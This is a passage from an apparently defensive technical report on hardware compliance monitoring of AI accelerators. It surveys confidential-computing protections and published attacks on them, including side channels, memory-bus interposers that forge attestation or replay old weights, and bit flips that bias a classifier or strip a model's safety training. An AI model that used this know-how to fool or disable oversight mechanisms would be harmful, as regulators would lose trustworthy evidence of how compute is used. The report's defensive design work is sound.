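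The CPU first measures the virtual machine's image and then starts the machine. The GPU's controllers check their firmware in sequence, and the GPU then blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the protected part of its memory. Gu and colleagues tried to read every register address in normal mode and again in confidential mode, after this blocking. The share of addresses that returned a value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. In confidential mode, 1,042 locations were still readable, and Gu and colleagues ask Nvidia to explain what they do and why they must stay readable.

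The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 session keys from it, with separate keys for different engines, directions and privilege levels. The virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation report, which contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and queries an Nvidia server to confirm that the GPU's certificates are still valid.

The virtual machine next sends its own report and the GPU's to a key server, which returns the key for the weight file only if both reports satisfy a policy. In a compliance scheme, the authority would run this server. Schambach and colleagues add a second check to protect the key from the Kubernetes administrator. Their server first approves the virtual machine and GPU, then waits for a measurement of the AI application before it sends the key. An administrator who starts a different program inside the virtual machine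 gets no key. The system also turns off the guest operating system's memory-dump functions so that an administrator can't use them to copy the key out of the approved program. Both protections depend on the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system, behaving correctly.

The application then decrypts the weights in the virtual machine's memory and should compare their hash with the approved value at this point. The application reads the weights as plaintext, but the CPU encrypts them again whenever it writes them to the memory chips. *PipeLLM* (2024) explains that this encryption is separate from the encryption on the link to the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory.

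To move the weights, the driver encrypts them with a session key using AES-GCM and puts them in a staging buffer, an unprotected area of memory that both the driver and the GPU can access. The GPU fetches them over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices, and decrypts them into its protected region. AES-GCM also produces a tag that works like a MAC, so the GPU can detect any change to the data. Each channel keeps a counter that increases with every transfer, so replayed data fails the check.

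Nvidia says its driver encrypts and signs commands and GPU programs in the same way. Gu and colleagues could not confirm this for CUDA, Nvidia's main programming system, because its source code is closed.

| Where the weights are | Form | Who could change them |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's disk | Encrypted | The owner, but the application's hash check should fail |
| Virtual machine's memory | Plaintext inside the CPU, encrypted in the memory chips | Software in the virtual machine, or a host that defeats the CPU's TEE |
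| Staging buffer and PCIe | Encrypted, with a tag | The host, but the GPU rejects the result |
| H100 memory | Plaintext | Any GPU program that the virtual machine runs |
| NVLink between H100s | Plaintext | Someone with access to the links or switches |
| NVLink between B200s | Encrypted, with authentication | Someone with access to the links, but the receiving GPU should reject the result |

A TEE keeps outsiders away from the weights but does not make the weights read-only. Programs in the virtual machine can write to the GPU's protected region, so another GPU program in the same virtual machine could overwrite the weights, either by mistake or because an attacker had exploited a bug in it. The GPU's attestation report would not show the change, because it covers only firmware and settings. A compliance device would need to hash the weights again at intervals or block writes to them, which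 a classifier does not need to make while it runs.

Limits on isolation within a GPU also weaken Petrie and Aarne's option of running a checking model on the accelerator it monitors. Gu and colleagues' test machine could assign a whole GPU to only one virtual machine. If the checking model and the owner's job share that GPU, they share one protected region, which keeps the host out but does not separate them from each other. Nvidia GPUs can be divided into smaller instances, but Gu and colleagues cite published research that found flaws in the isolation between instances.

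Encrypting everything through a staging buffer takes extra work, and Nvidia plans to replace this method. Nvidia's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* lists a second method, in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's memory directly and hardware encrypts the PCIe link. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux first supported encrypted PCIe links in February 2026, while release 590 of Nvidia's driver still used staging buffers on both GPU generations.

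### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

Data-centre GPUs keep weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, data in this memory is unencrypted but protected by access controls. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) say in *CloakLM* that the same is true of Blackwell, the next generation. The GPU reads the weights every time it runs the model, and they argue that encrypting HBM would slow these reads too much.

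A designer should assume that HBM on the B200 is plaintext, because Jain and colleagues address that memory specifically and give a technical reason why it is unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) appears to disagree, describing weights as encrypted in GPU memory as well as on the links. But Asad and Grunseid measured speed and took the security guarantees as given.

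At least one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, does encrypt traffic between the GPU and its external memory, according to Nvidia's release notes. The card's memory is in separate chips on the circuit board, where an attacker can reach the wiring without opening a chip package.

It is unclear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its memory or only controls access to it. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single security domain with protected memory, but "protected" could mean either. A government that planned to rely on Rubin would have to ask Nvidia which it is.

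Plaintext HBM threatens the secrecy of the weights more than their integrity. Gu and colleagues note that probing inside the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which is why Nvidia excludes it from the threat model. But an owner with thousands of GPUs can afford to destroy several, and one success would permanently reveal the classifier's weights. To change the classifier's behaviour, the owner would have to repeat the attack on every GPU and leave each one running.

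Hopper and Blackwell also differ in how they protect the links between GPUs. On Hopper, Nvidia's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to keep it fast. Blackwell has encryption circuits in the links. According to a reply on Nvidia's developer forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, encrypted links run at nearly full speed. However, Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–18% loss of bandwidth, and small transfers between GPUs took about four times as long.

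### What isolation costs

Published overheads for running language models inside TEEs range from nothing measurable to more than 60%. Asad and Grunseid compared eight B200s with confidential mode on and off, using the same server, disks and models, with TDX on the CPU. Schambach and colleagues tested one H200 with TDX. The figures below are reported losses of throughput, the number of tokens (pieces of text) the system processes per second.

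| Source | Hardware and model | Setting | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama-3.1-8B | Batch of 1 | 62.8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama-3.1-8B | Batch of 64 | 35.0% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Nemotron-3-Super-120B | Standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 1.7–2.8% |
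| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14.4% |
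| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training two in-house models | 16-bit precision | 10–13% |

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost the same speed in confidential mode as in normal mode. Most of the delay on a single GPU comes from submitting work to it. Asad and Grunseid found that each submission took 3.5 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command crosses an encrypted channel. A language model may need about 180 submissions for each step of its output, so the extra 12 microseconds add up to roughly 2 milliseconds. In a test program that imitated a language model, each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded the whole step once and submitted it as a single unit, the step took only 1.04 times as long.

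Standard software also copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With the Nemotron model, these two steps cannot overlap in either mode, so confidential mode slows it down little. Encrypting NVLink traffic further slows systems with several GPUs, which is why the eight-GPU system slows down more than the four-GPU system running the same model.

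The two 8-billion-parameter models lose about the same amount at 64 requests, despite running on different GPUs and software. This suggests that Schambach and colleagues' figures also reflect software not adapted to confidential mode, though they did not test this. They describe their system's overhead as negligible, which is accurate for the layer they add on top of a protected virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid work at the company Confidential.ai, and Nvidia's report of minimal overheads also comes from its own test, so an independent repeat of the low Blackwell figures would be useful.

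These delays hardly matter for a compliance classifier that runs once a minute. Loading is slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6. At that rate, a 15-gigabyte model would take about four seconds to load, far less time than PAL\*M took to hash a model of that size.

Confidential mode also hides and changes evidence that a compliance device might use. Nvidia disables detailed profiling in this mode so that profiling tools cannot leak protected data. The mode can also lower power draw. With 64 requests to Qwen3-8B, the B200 drew 687 watts normally and 543 watts in confidential mode, because it spent more time waiting. A classifier trained on power readings from ordinary jobs might misclassify confidential ones, so its developers would need examples of both.

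### Attacks that read protected data

Software-only attacks are especially useful to a chip's owner, who already has administrator rights on the host and can run the same program on every machine. Most of these attacks exploit hardware that protected and unprotected programs share, such as the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can often infer which cache entries another program has used by timing its own accesses. Processors also execute some instructions before determining whether they are needed, and discarding the results does not remove every trace.

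Foreshadow, an attack on SGX that Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, exploited a flaw in Intel's processors, which could start working with data in the cache before they had finished checking permission to read it. The researchers used the flaw to read enclave memory, including the keys that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could produce valid reports for enclaves that did not exist. Intel issued microcode that clears the innermost cache when the processor leaves an enclave, and fixed the flaw in later chips.

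Daniel Moghimi's Downfall (2023) exploited an instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory. On affected Intel processors, the instruction could leak leftover data from an internal buffer shared by programs on the same core. Moghimi used it to steal encryption keys from other programs, and data in SGX enclaves was also at risk. Intel's microcode fix stops the leak but slows some workloads, particularly those heavy in vector arithmetic, by as much as half. Newer Intel designs do not have the flaw.

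Ciphertext can leak information even if nobody decrypts it. SEV always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext, and the hypervisor could read that ciphertext, so it could see when a value changed or returned to an earlier one. HyperTheft, published in 2024, used these patterns to recover the weights of neural networks inside a TEE. AMD's newest server processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, and TDX blocks such reads by host software. Neither measure hides ciphertext from an interposer on the memory wiring.

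TDXRay, an attack published in 2026, reconstructs the prompts that users send to a language model running inside TDX. The model's tokeniser looks up pieces of text in a table, so the memory locations it reads depend on the prompt. Host software can observe which 64-byte blocks it reads, even though TDX encrypts the memory. According to *OTRO* (2026), TDXRay reconstructed prompts with more than 90% similarity across several model families. *OTRO* tests oblivious memory, a defence that makes the pattern of reads independent of the text.

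The owner of a compliance device usually supplies the workload it examines, so leaked inputs would tell the owner little new. Leaked weights would help the owner more, and the same type of weakness can expose them. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from an SGX enclave by observing its memory accesses during activation functions, the non-linear steps between a network's layers. Common implementations of these functions read different memory locations depending on their input. Programmers can prevent this leak with code that always reads the same locations.

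*Lost in the Pages* (2025) reports that SEV-SNP leaves 228 performance counters visible to the hypervisor, which can use them to infer what a virtual machine is doing.

An attacker can do the most damage by extracting the key that signs attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only way to extract the root seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors derive their attestation keys. Buhren and Krachenfels had needed to disturb each processor's voltage to reach such secrets. A software attack needs no physical access, and a verifier may have to stop trusting the whole generation if updates cannot replace the seed.

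### Attacks that change data or execution

CacheWarp, which Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues disclosed in 2023, was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. When a program writes a value, the new value may stay in the cache before it reaches main memory. The hypervisor could use a processor instruction to discard the cached copy, leaving the virtual machine with the previous value. The researchers logged in to a protected machine without its password and gained full control of it. AMD fixed the flaw on Zen 3 processors with a microcode update. It offered no fix for the two earlier generations, whose versions of SEV were not designed to protect integrity.

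A classifier's final decision would be an obvious target for this kind of attack. If the firmware writes "training" over an earlier "inference" and the hypervisor discards the write, the device signs "inference" even though its weights are intact.

StackWarp, a vulnerability disclosed in January 2026, affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A program keeps its temporary data and return addresses in memory called the stack, and the processor tracks the current position in the stack with a pointer. A circuit in AMD's chips speeds up changes to this pointer. When host software switched a processor setting at the wrong moment, the circuit lost synchronisation, and the pointer inside the protected virtual machine moved by a predictable amount. The program then used the wrong data or returned to the wrong place. AMD has released microcode to fix the flaw.

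Some attacks exploit the interface between the virtual machine and its host. A virtual machine under SEV-SNP sometimes needs the hypervisor to handle an operation, and a special interrupt starts the exchange. *WeSee* (2024) showed that a malicious hypervisor could send this interrupt without a request, causing the virtual machine's own code to copy data in or out for the attacker. Linux developers responded by making the virtual machine check that the instruction it was running could have caused the interrupt.

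RMPocalypse, which Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde presented in 2025, attacked the page-ownership table. The table protects memory from the host, including the memory that holds the table, but only once the processor has finished setting it up. A malicious host could alter the table before then and undo SEV-SNP's guarantees. AMD issued firmware updates. Host software could also interfere with protected programs by changing the processor's voltage, as in Plundervolt, or its instructions, as with the forged AMD microcode patches.

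TDX moves many of these decisions into Intel-signed firmware, which can have bugs of its own. In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), reviewers examined version 1.5 with the help of Google's Gemini model and wrote working exploits for some of the bugs they found. They compare the firmware's scope to that of an entire operating system.

Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's GPUs leave some of the traffic around encrypted data unprotected. The driver encrypts each command to the GPU's main controller but leaves the commands' queue positions as plaintext in shared memory. A malicious host might change these positions to reorder, repeat or omit commands. Signals that report the end of memory scrubbing (the erasure of old data) also lack protection, so a host might forge one to falsely report to the driver that the GPU had erased a secret. Transfer times also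 reveal some information about transfer sizes. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information and making transfer times more uniform. They reported their findings to Nvidia but did not show that an attacker could use these weaknesses to alter weights.

### A processor that runs nothing for its owner

Almost all these attacks require the owner's software to share something with the protected program, such as a core, a cache or a hypervisor. A small dedicated compliance processor could avoid sharing any of these with the owner's software. Apple's Secure Enclave has used a similar arrangement since 2013. It is a separate processor on the same chip as the iPhone's main processor, and it keeps fingerprint data and keys away from the main operating system.

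The compliance processor would have its own cores and caches, so the owner's programs could not collect leftover data from it, as Foreshadow and Downfall do, or time its cache, as TDXRay does. It would need no hypervisor, so nobody could discard its writes, rearrange its pages or send it false interrupts. The owner's software should also have no access to its performance counters. The processor's firmware could be far smaller than a TEE's firmware and guest operating system combined, which would make a thorough review or a formal proof more realistic.

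Several parts of a TEE would still be useful on such a processor, including key release. Access controls inside the chip could stop the code that handles messages from writing to the weights. This matters because the owner can send the device any message, and a bug in the code that reads it would be as serious as one in a boot ROM. The link to the accelerator would need encryption, authentication tags and counters like those on Nvidia's PCIe link. These measures should also cover queue positions and completion signals, which Nvidia leaves unprotected.

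A separate processor can still leak information through its response times. If it took longer to respond when a workload was close to its threshold, an owner could use the delay to disguise the workload better. The device should therefore report its verdicts on a fixed schedule. Its power use and radio emissions may also reveal information, and separate cores do not prevent deliberate voltage faults.

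Isolation also depends on the size of the network. A classifier with ten million one-byte weights needs 10 megabytes, which could fit in memory on the processor. An 8-billion-parameter language model that checks instruction logs needs 8 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. It would have to share the accelerator with the workload it monitors, or run on a larger dedicated chip with external memory, whose wiring the owner may be able to reach.

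## Attacks on the memory bus

A processor reaches its external memory through a bus, a set of wires that carries addresses, commands and data. Most servers keep their memory on DIMMs, removable modules that plug into slots on the main board. Anyone who can open the case can therefore put a device between a module and its slot. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the data on these wires, but four attacks published in 2024 and 2025 bypassed this protection with equipment costing between $10 and $1,000.

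### Why servers gave up replay protection

The first SGX chips protected their memory more thoroughly than today's servers do. They changed the encryption on every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. They also kept a tree of counters and MACs, with its root inside the processor, which let the processor detect if someone had altered a block of memory or replaced it with an old copy.

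This protection was slow and covered little memory. To read one block, the processor might also have to fetch several levels of the tree. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel abandoned it for servers. The company had expected programs to use small amounts of protected memory, but cloud customers began to put whole applications inside enclaves. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the redesign aimed to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That 2,048-fold increase would have required four more levels in the tree, since each extra level multiplies the memory it can cover by eight.

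Intel's server chips instead use AES-XTS, which encrypts each 16-byte block with a secret key and the block's address. It needs no tree or counters, so it slows the chip only by adding a small delay to each memory access. Johnson and colleagues list protection against hardware attacks on integrity and against hardware replay as present in the original SGX but absent from the server version. The data stays secret only if an attacker sees the ciphertext once and can't watch it while the system is changing the data. AMD's SEV uses a similar method and never had a tree.

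### What equal ciphertexts reveal

This kind of encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext *c* depends only on the key *K*, the address *a* and the data *p*:

*c* = E(*K*, *a*, *p*)

Suppose a compliance device writes its latest verdict to two addresses in external memory once a minute. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

| Time | Verdict | Ciphertext at address 4096 | Ciphertext at address 8192 |
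|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Inference | 7C1E | 03B9 |
| 10:01 | Inference | 7C1E | 03B9 |
| 10:02 | Training | A94F | E260 |
| 10:03 | Inference | 7C1E | 03B9 |

An owner watching address 4096 can see that the verdict changed at 10:02 and then changed back. An owner who also knows that the accelerator was running inference at 10:00 can infer that 7C1E means "inference" at that address, and can then read every later verdict without the key. Early SGX would have produced a different ciphertext in every row.

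This attack works best on data with few possible values. Sixteen one-byte weights have far too many combinations to list, and because the weights are fixed, an observer sees only one ciphertext per address. Signing keys are more exposed. Many signing programs look up values in a small table in an order that depends on the secret key, so an observer who can match each lookup to a table entry can work out the key.

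An attacker who can also write to the memory can replay old ciphertext. If the owner puts 7C1E back at 10:02, the processor decrypts it as "inference" and cannot detect that it is a minute old.

### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

The table compares the four attacks. The costs of the first two come from SecurityWeek, the upper limit on WireTap's cost comes from Keysight (2025), and the cost of TEE.fail comes from Chuang and colleagues. All four attacks generally also require control of the host's software, which a chip's owner already has.

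| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Physical access | Effect on memory | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Once, to a memory module | Alters and replays | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Brief, to install an interposer | Alters and replays | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Interposer and analyser attached during the attack | Observes only | Intel: out of scope |
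| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and analyser attached during the attack | Observes only | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed the small chip that reports a DIMM's size at startup so that it reported more memory than the module had. The extra addresses then led to cells that already had an address, which is called aliasing. SEV-SNP's page-ownership table blocked the host from a protected page at its normal address but not at its alias. The data stayed encrypted, but the researchers could copy old ciphertext and put it back later. They used this to replace a virtual machine's recorded measurement, so that an altered machine passed attestation.

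AMD's updates make the processor check for aliases at startup, as Intel's server chips already did. According to *Rogue Memory*, a web summary of the research, Intel's chips also mark in the memory itself which addresses are protected, and these measures blocked BadRAM's aliasing.

A startup check can only detect aliases that exist at startup. For Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that behaves normally while the computer boots, then creates aliases. KU Leuven says the attack needs only limited access to a server's motherboard.

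The damage was worst on SGX because, as Johnson and colleagues note, all enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. When the interposer redirected a victim's memory into the researchers' own enclave, the processor decrypted it, so they could read and write the victim's data as plaintext. Intel acknowledges that attackers can reach attestation keys this way. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so there the researchers could only move and replay ciphertext, but that was enough to get around AMD's fix for BadRAM.

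WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, reads memory traffic without changing anything in memory. Its interposer copies the traffic to a logic analyser, an instrument that records electrical signals, and the attackers build a dictionary of ciphertexts like the one in the example. The researchers slowed the memory down so that cheap second-hand equipment could record the traffic. SC Media reports that they extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

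### TEE.fail and the borrowed GPU

TEE.fail removed much of the hope that newer hardware would be harder to attack. Of the three earlier attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4, whereas current servers use DDR5, which is faster and has a different bus design. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected, and Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5.

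Reading a memory bus used to look expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 study by Lee, Jung and colleagues, put the cost at about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues. The 2020 attack read only the addresses, which travel unencrypted, and inferred secrets from the pattern of accesses. The TEE.fail equipment also reads the data lines, and its makers built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

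The equipment observes only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least 16 DDR5 channels before SGX or TDX will start. The researchers therefore modified the operating system so that the data they wanted would travel over that channel. They also had to stop the processor from keeping this data in its cache, where it would never cross the bus. A thief who briefly got into a server room could not easily do all this, but a chip's owner could.

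The researchers' main target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a program signed by Intel that certifies the attestation keys on each machine. SGX and TDX both depend on it. The researchers recovered its key by observing it sign once, and could then certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign arbitrary SGX or TDX reports on any computer, with no TEE running. The machine they attacked had the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a platform with no known security updates missing, so a verifier that required this status would have accepted the forgeries.

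In the result that matters most for AI hardware, Chuang and colleagues got two programs to pass Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection. One was a Jupyter notebook (a tool for running code interactively) and the other was a chat interface for a language model. They tested dstack, Phala Network software that runs applications inside TDX and can combine the CPU's attestation with a GPU's. They forged the TDX report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own.

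The attack relayed a genuine report from an uncompromised GPU. This worked because the link between a GPU and a job depends on honest software in the CPU's protected virtual machine. If the virtual machine's report is forged, there may be no such software and no encrypted session with the GPU. PAL\*M's evidence that a particular virtual machine and GPU did a piece of work would then fail too.

Chuang and colleagues also showed that better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not be enough, by extracting a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret Network, a blockchain with private contracts. They used it to obtain a master key shared by all the network's machines. On AMD's Zen 5, they recovered signing keys from the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL running inside a protected virtual machine. Neither Zen 5's ciphertext hiding nor OpenSSL's constant-time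 code, whose running time does not depend on the key, protects against an observer who can recognise repeated ciphertexts on the memory bus.

### "Out of scope"

The makers do not dispute these results. Intel says AES-XTS cannot protect against these attacks, refers to its 2021 paper, and does not plan to list the DDR4 attacks as vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia's position is less well documented. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* lists Nvidia with Intel and AMD as makers that exclude physical attacks, and Nvidia's own published exclusions cover opening the GPU's package.

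This position is defensible for an ordinary cloud customer, who fears a dishonest administrator or a hacker who has taken over the host, and relies on the cloud company's physical security to keep interposers out. In a compliance scheme, the attacker controls that physical security. Intel suggests that platform owners show which machines they control, so that others can judge how well those machines are physically protected. A regulator would learn from this evidence that the company it is supposed to check controls the machine.

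Claims about replay protection can also mislead because of the makers' exclusions. AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP says that a virtual machine will always read the value it last wrote to a private page, and Johnson and colleagues list replay protection for server SGX. Both claims concern attacks by software, and on current server memory neither holds against an owner with an active interposer. The counters on Nvidia's encrypted PCIe link detect replay, but only on that link.

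The TEE.fail interposer only observes traffic, so *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* mistakenly describes TEE.fail attackers as replaying copied ciphertext. Deterministic encryption makes replay possible, but replay also requires a device that can interfere with the traffic, as Battering RAM's does.

### False reports and changed weights

A stolen attestation key makes a compliance scheme's reports worthless even if nobody has altered the weights in memory. The owner could leave the approved classifier unchanged in one machine and use the key to sign false reports about a second machine that has no classifier. Checking the weights more carefully would not help, because the forger decides what the report lists.

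The number of keys an owner must steal depends on the verifier. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, one key is enough for all the owner's machines. If it keeps a register and requires a particular key from each device, the owner has to extract the keys one by one. At WireTap's rate of 45 minutes per key, extracting keys from 10,000 machines would take about 312 days with one set of equipment, or about a month with ten. These figures exclude installation time, but the work is within reach of a large company. The authority could revoke a key it knew was stolen, but an interposer that only observes may leave no trace of the theft in the device's records.

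Aliasing and replay threaten the weights directly, but what an attacker can do to them depends on the system. On server SGX, Battering RAM's plaintext access would let an owner write any weights they chose. On SEV-SNP, an attacker without the key can only restore earlier contents or write blocks that decrypt to random-looking values. Each such block would scramble 16 one-byte weights. Scrambling weights might ruin a classifier, but it would be a poor way to make it return "inference" every time.

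Restoring earlier memory contents could be more useful to the owner. Suppose a running device replaces version 1 of its classifier with version 2. An owner who knew a blind spot in version 1 could put the old blocks back after the device had hashed the new ones. The device would then report version 2 while running version 1, and the minimum version number in its fuses would not prevent this. Verdicts and thresholds in external memory are even easier targets because they are small and the owner may know their earlier values.

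Intel says that an optional mode on its newer server chips, which stores a MAC with each memory block, gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. A MAC alone cannot reveal a replay if the attacker restores the old MAC along with the old data. Detecting this replay requires a record of the current version in a place the attacker cannot reach, such as the counters at the top of the integrity tree in older versions of SGX.

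### DDRop and the software attacks of 2026

In September 2026, a team that included several of the BadRAM researchers published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), which describes an active attack on DDR5. The paper explains that the redesigned DDR5 bus makes the earlier aliasing methods impractical. The team's interposer instead blocks some writes. It causes an error that the memory module responds to, then hides the module's alert from the processor. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

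The device works at the memory's full speed, so it avoids the slowdown that might have exposed earlier DDR5 interposers, and an attacker can install it in minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the device's cost at under $200. On TDX, the researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation reports. The effect on SEV-SNP was more limited. A software patch is not feasible, and Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models.

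DDRop is a particular problem for a device that loads weights into external memory. If the interposer drops the writes that install version 2, version 1 stays in memory. The device could detect this by hashing the weights after reading them back from memory, instead of as they arrive from storage. It would have to make sure that it read them from the external memory and not from its cache.

In 2026, attackers also forged AMD's reports without touching the board. AMD's processors route memory requests through an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which the motherboard's firmware helps set up, and the host controls that firmware. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, in which malicious firmware leaves the routing unlocked and diverts the writes that should set up SEV-SNP's page-ownership table. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware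 security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time on Zen 5, and that AMD has issued firmware updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack, published in September, that sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. Both attacks let the host read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its reports.

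*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* attacked AMD's Zen 3 attestation seed through software. It first exploited a flaw in how the security processor decrypts its firmware, then weak access controls on the circuit that reads the fuses. AMD can fix at least some of these software attacks with updates.

The bus attacks are harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode updates cannot change the memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic, and proposes that organisations endorse TEE machines as an additional basis for trust. Some blockchain projects now accept only machines they can trace to a known cloud provider, or particular processors on an approved list. Both approaches move trust from the chip to whoever guards it. An approved list could still help a treaty inspectorate if inspectors had examined and sealed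 each machine on it.

### Memory inside the package

These attacks need access to the wires between the processor and its memory. If both are in one package, there is no slot for an interposer, and an attacker has to open the package without destroying the connections, which takes laboratory skills rather than basic soldering. De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues suggest closely integrated memory as a remedy for aliasing, but its limited capacity makes it a poor replacement for a server's main memory.

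A compliance device needs much less memory. A small classifier could stay on the processor itself. An eight-gigabyte language model would fit easily in the H100's 80 gigabytes of stacked memory, but the chip package would be its only protection against a probe there.

Putting the weights inside the package is not enough if other parts of the scheme stay outside. TEE.fail defeated the H100's attestation, even though the GPU's memory was in its package, by attacking the CPU, whose memory was on ordinary DIMMs. A compliance device should therefore also keep its signing keys, thresholds, verdicts and working data in the package, and sign its own reports without relying on the server's TEE. If some memory has to stay outside, the device needs either checks that detect old data as well as altered data, or an enclosure that keeps the owner away from the wires.

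## Detecting or preventing changes to stored weights

A neural network can have billions of weights, but an attacker may need to change only one bit of one weight. In 2019 Adnan Siraj Rakin, Zhezhi He and Deliang Fan published a method for finding the most damaging bits in an image classifier. They flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in the weights of ResNet-18, a standard classifier, and its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered it by less than 1%.

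### How few bits an attacker needs

The weights in that experiment were 8-bit integers, and one flip can move such a weight by at most half of its range. Floating-point weights are more fragile. The common 16-bit format has five exponent bits, and the highest of these is 0 in any weight between −1 and 1. Changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, far larger than the other weights in its layer. *Terminal Brain Damage*, another attack from 2019, simulated flips of this kind. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar in *GPUHammer* (2025), a single flip could lower accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable.

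Language models are much larger but no more resistant to bit flips. According to *SBFA* (2025), an earlier attack called GenBFA needed only about three to ten flips to cause a large drop in the accuracy of language models with 8-bit weights. SBFA's own method needs one flip and works on both integer and floating-point weights. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that 25 flips can also remove a model's safety training, so that it produces harmful content without a malicious prompt. The paper suggests that models with lower-precision weights may be harder to attack in this way. An owner who made these 25 changes to a governed model would remove its safeguards while leaving almost every approved weight unchanged.

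A compliance classifier's owner gains more from biasing it than from ruining it, because a classifier that fails on everything will also fail on test workloads with known answers. Biasing it can be just as easy, since the last layer usually adds a fixed number, called a bias, to the score for each label. If flipping one bit changes the bias for "inference" from 0.5 to 32,768, the classifier will label every workload "inference". Test workloads would still expose this, so a careful attacker would look for flips that change the label only for certain inputs. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends targeted flips to agents, which use a language model to work through a task in several stages. A model that checks instruction logs for disguised training might well be such an agent.

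### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory without writing to them. It is useful when access controls block direct writes, but an owner who can write to the memory directly can change any bit without it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. Opening one row many thousands of times before the chip next refreshes its charges can drain cells in nearby rows and flip their bits. Newer memory is often more sensitive. Lin and colleagues cite measurements in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type used in phones.

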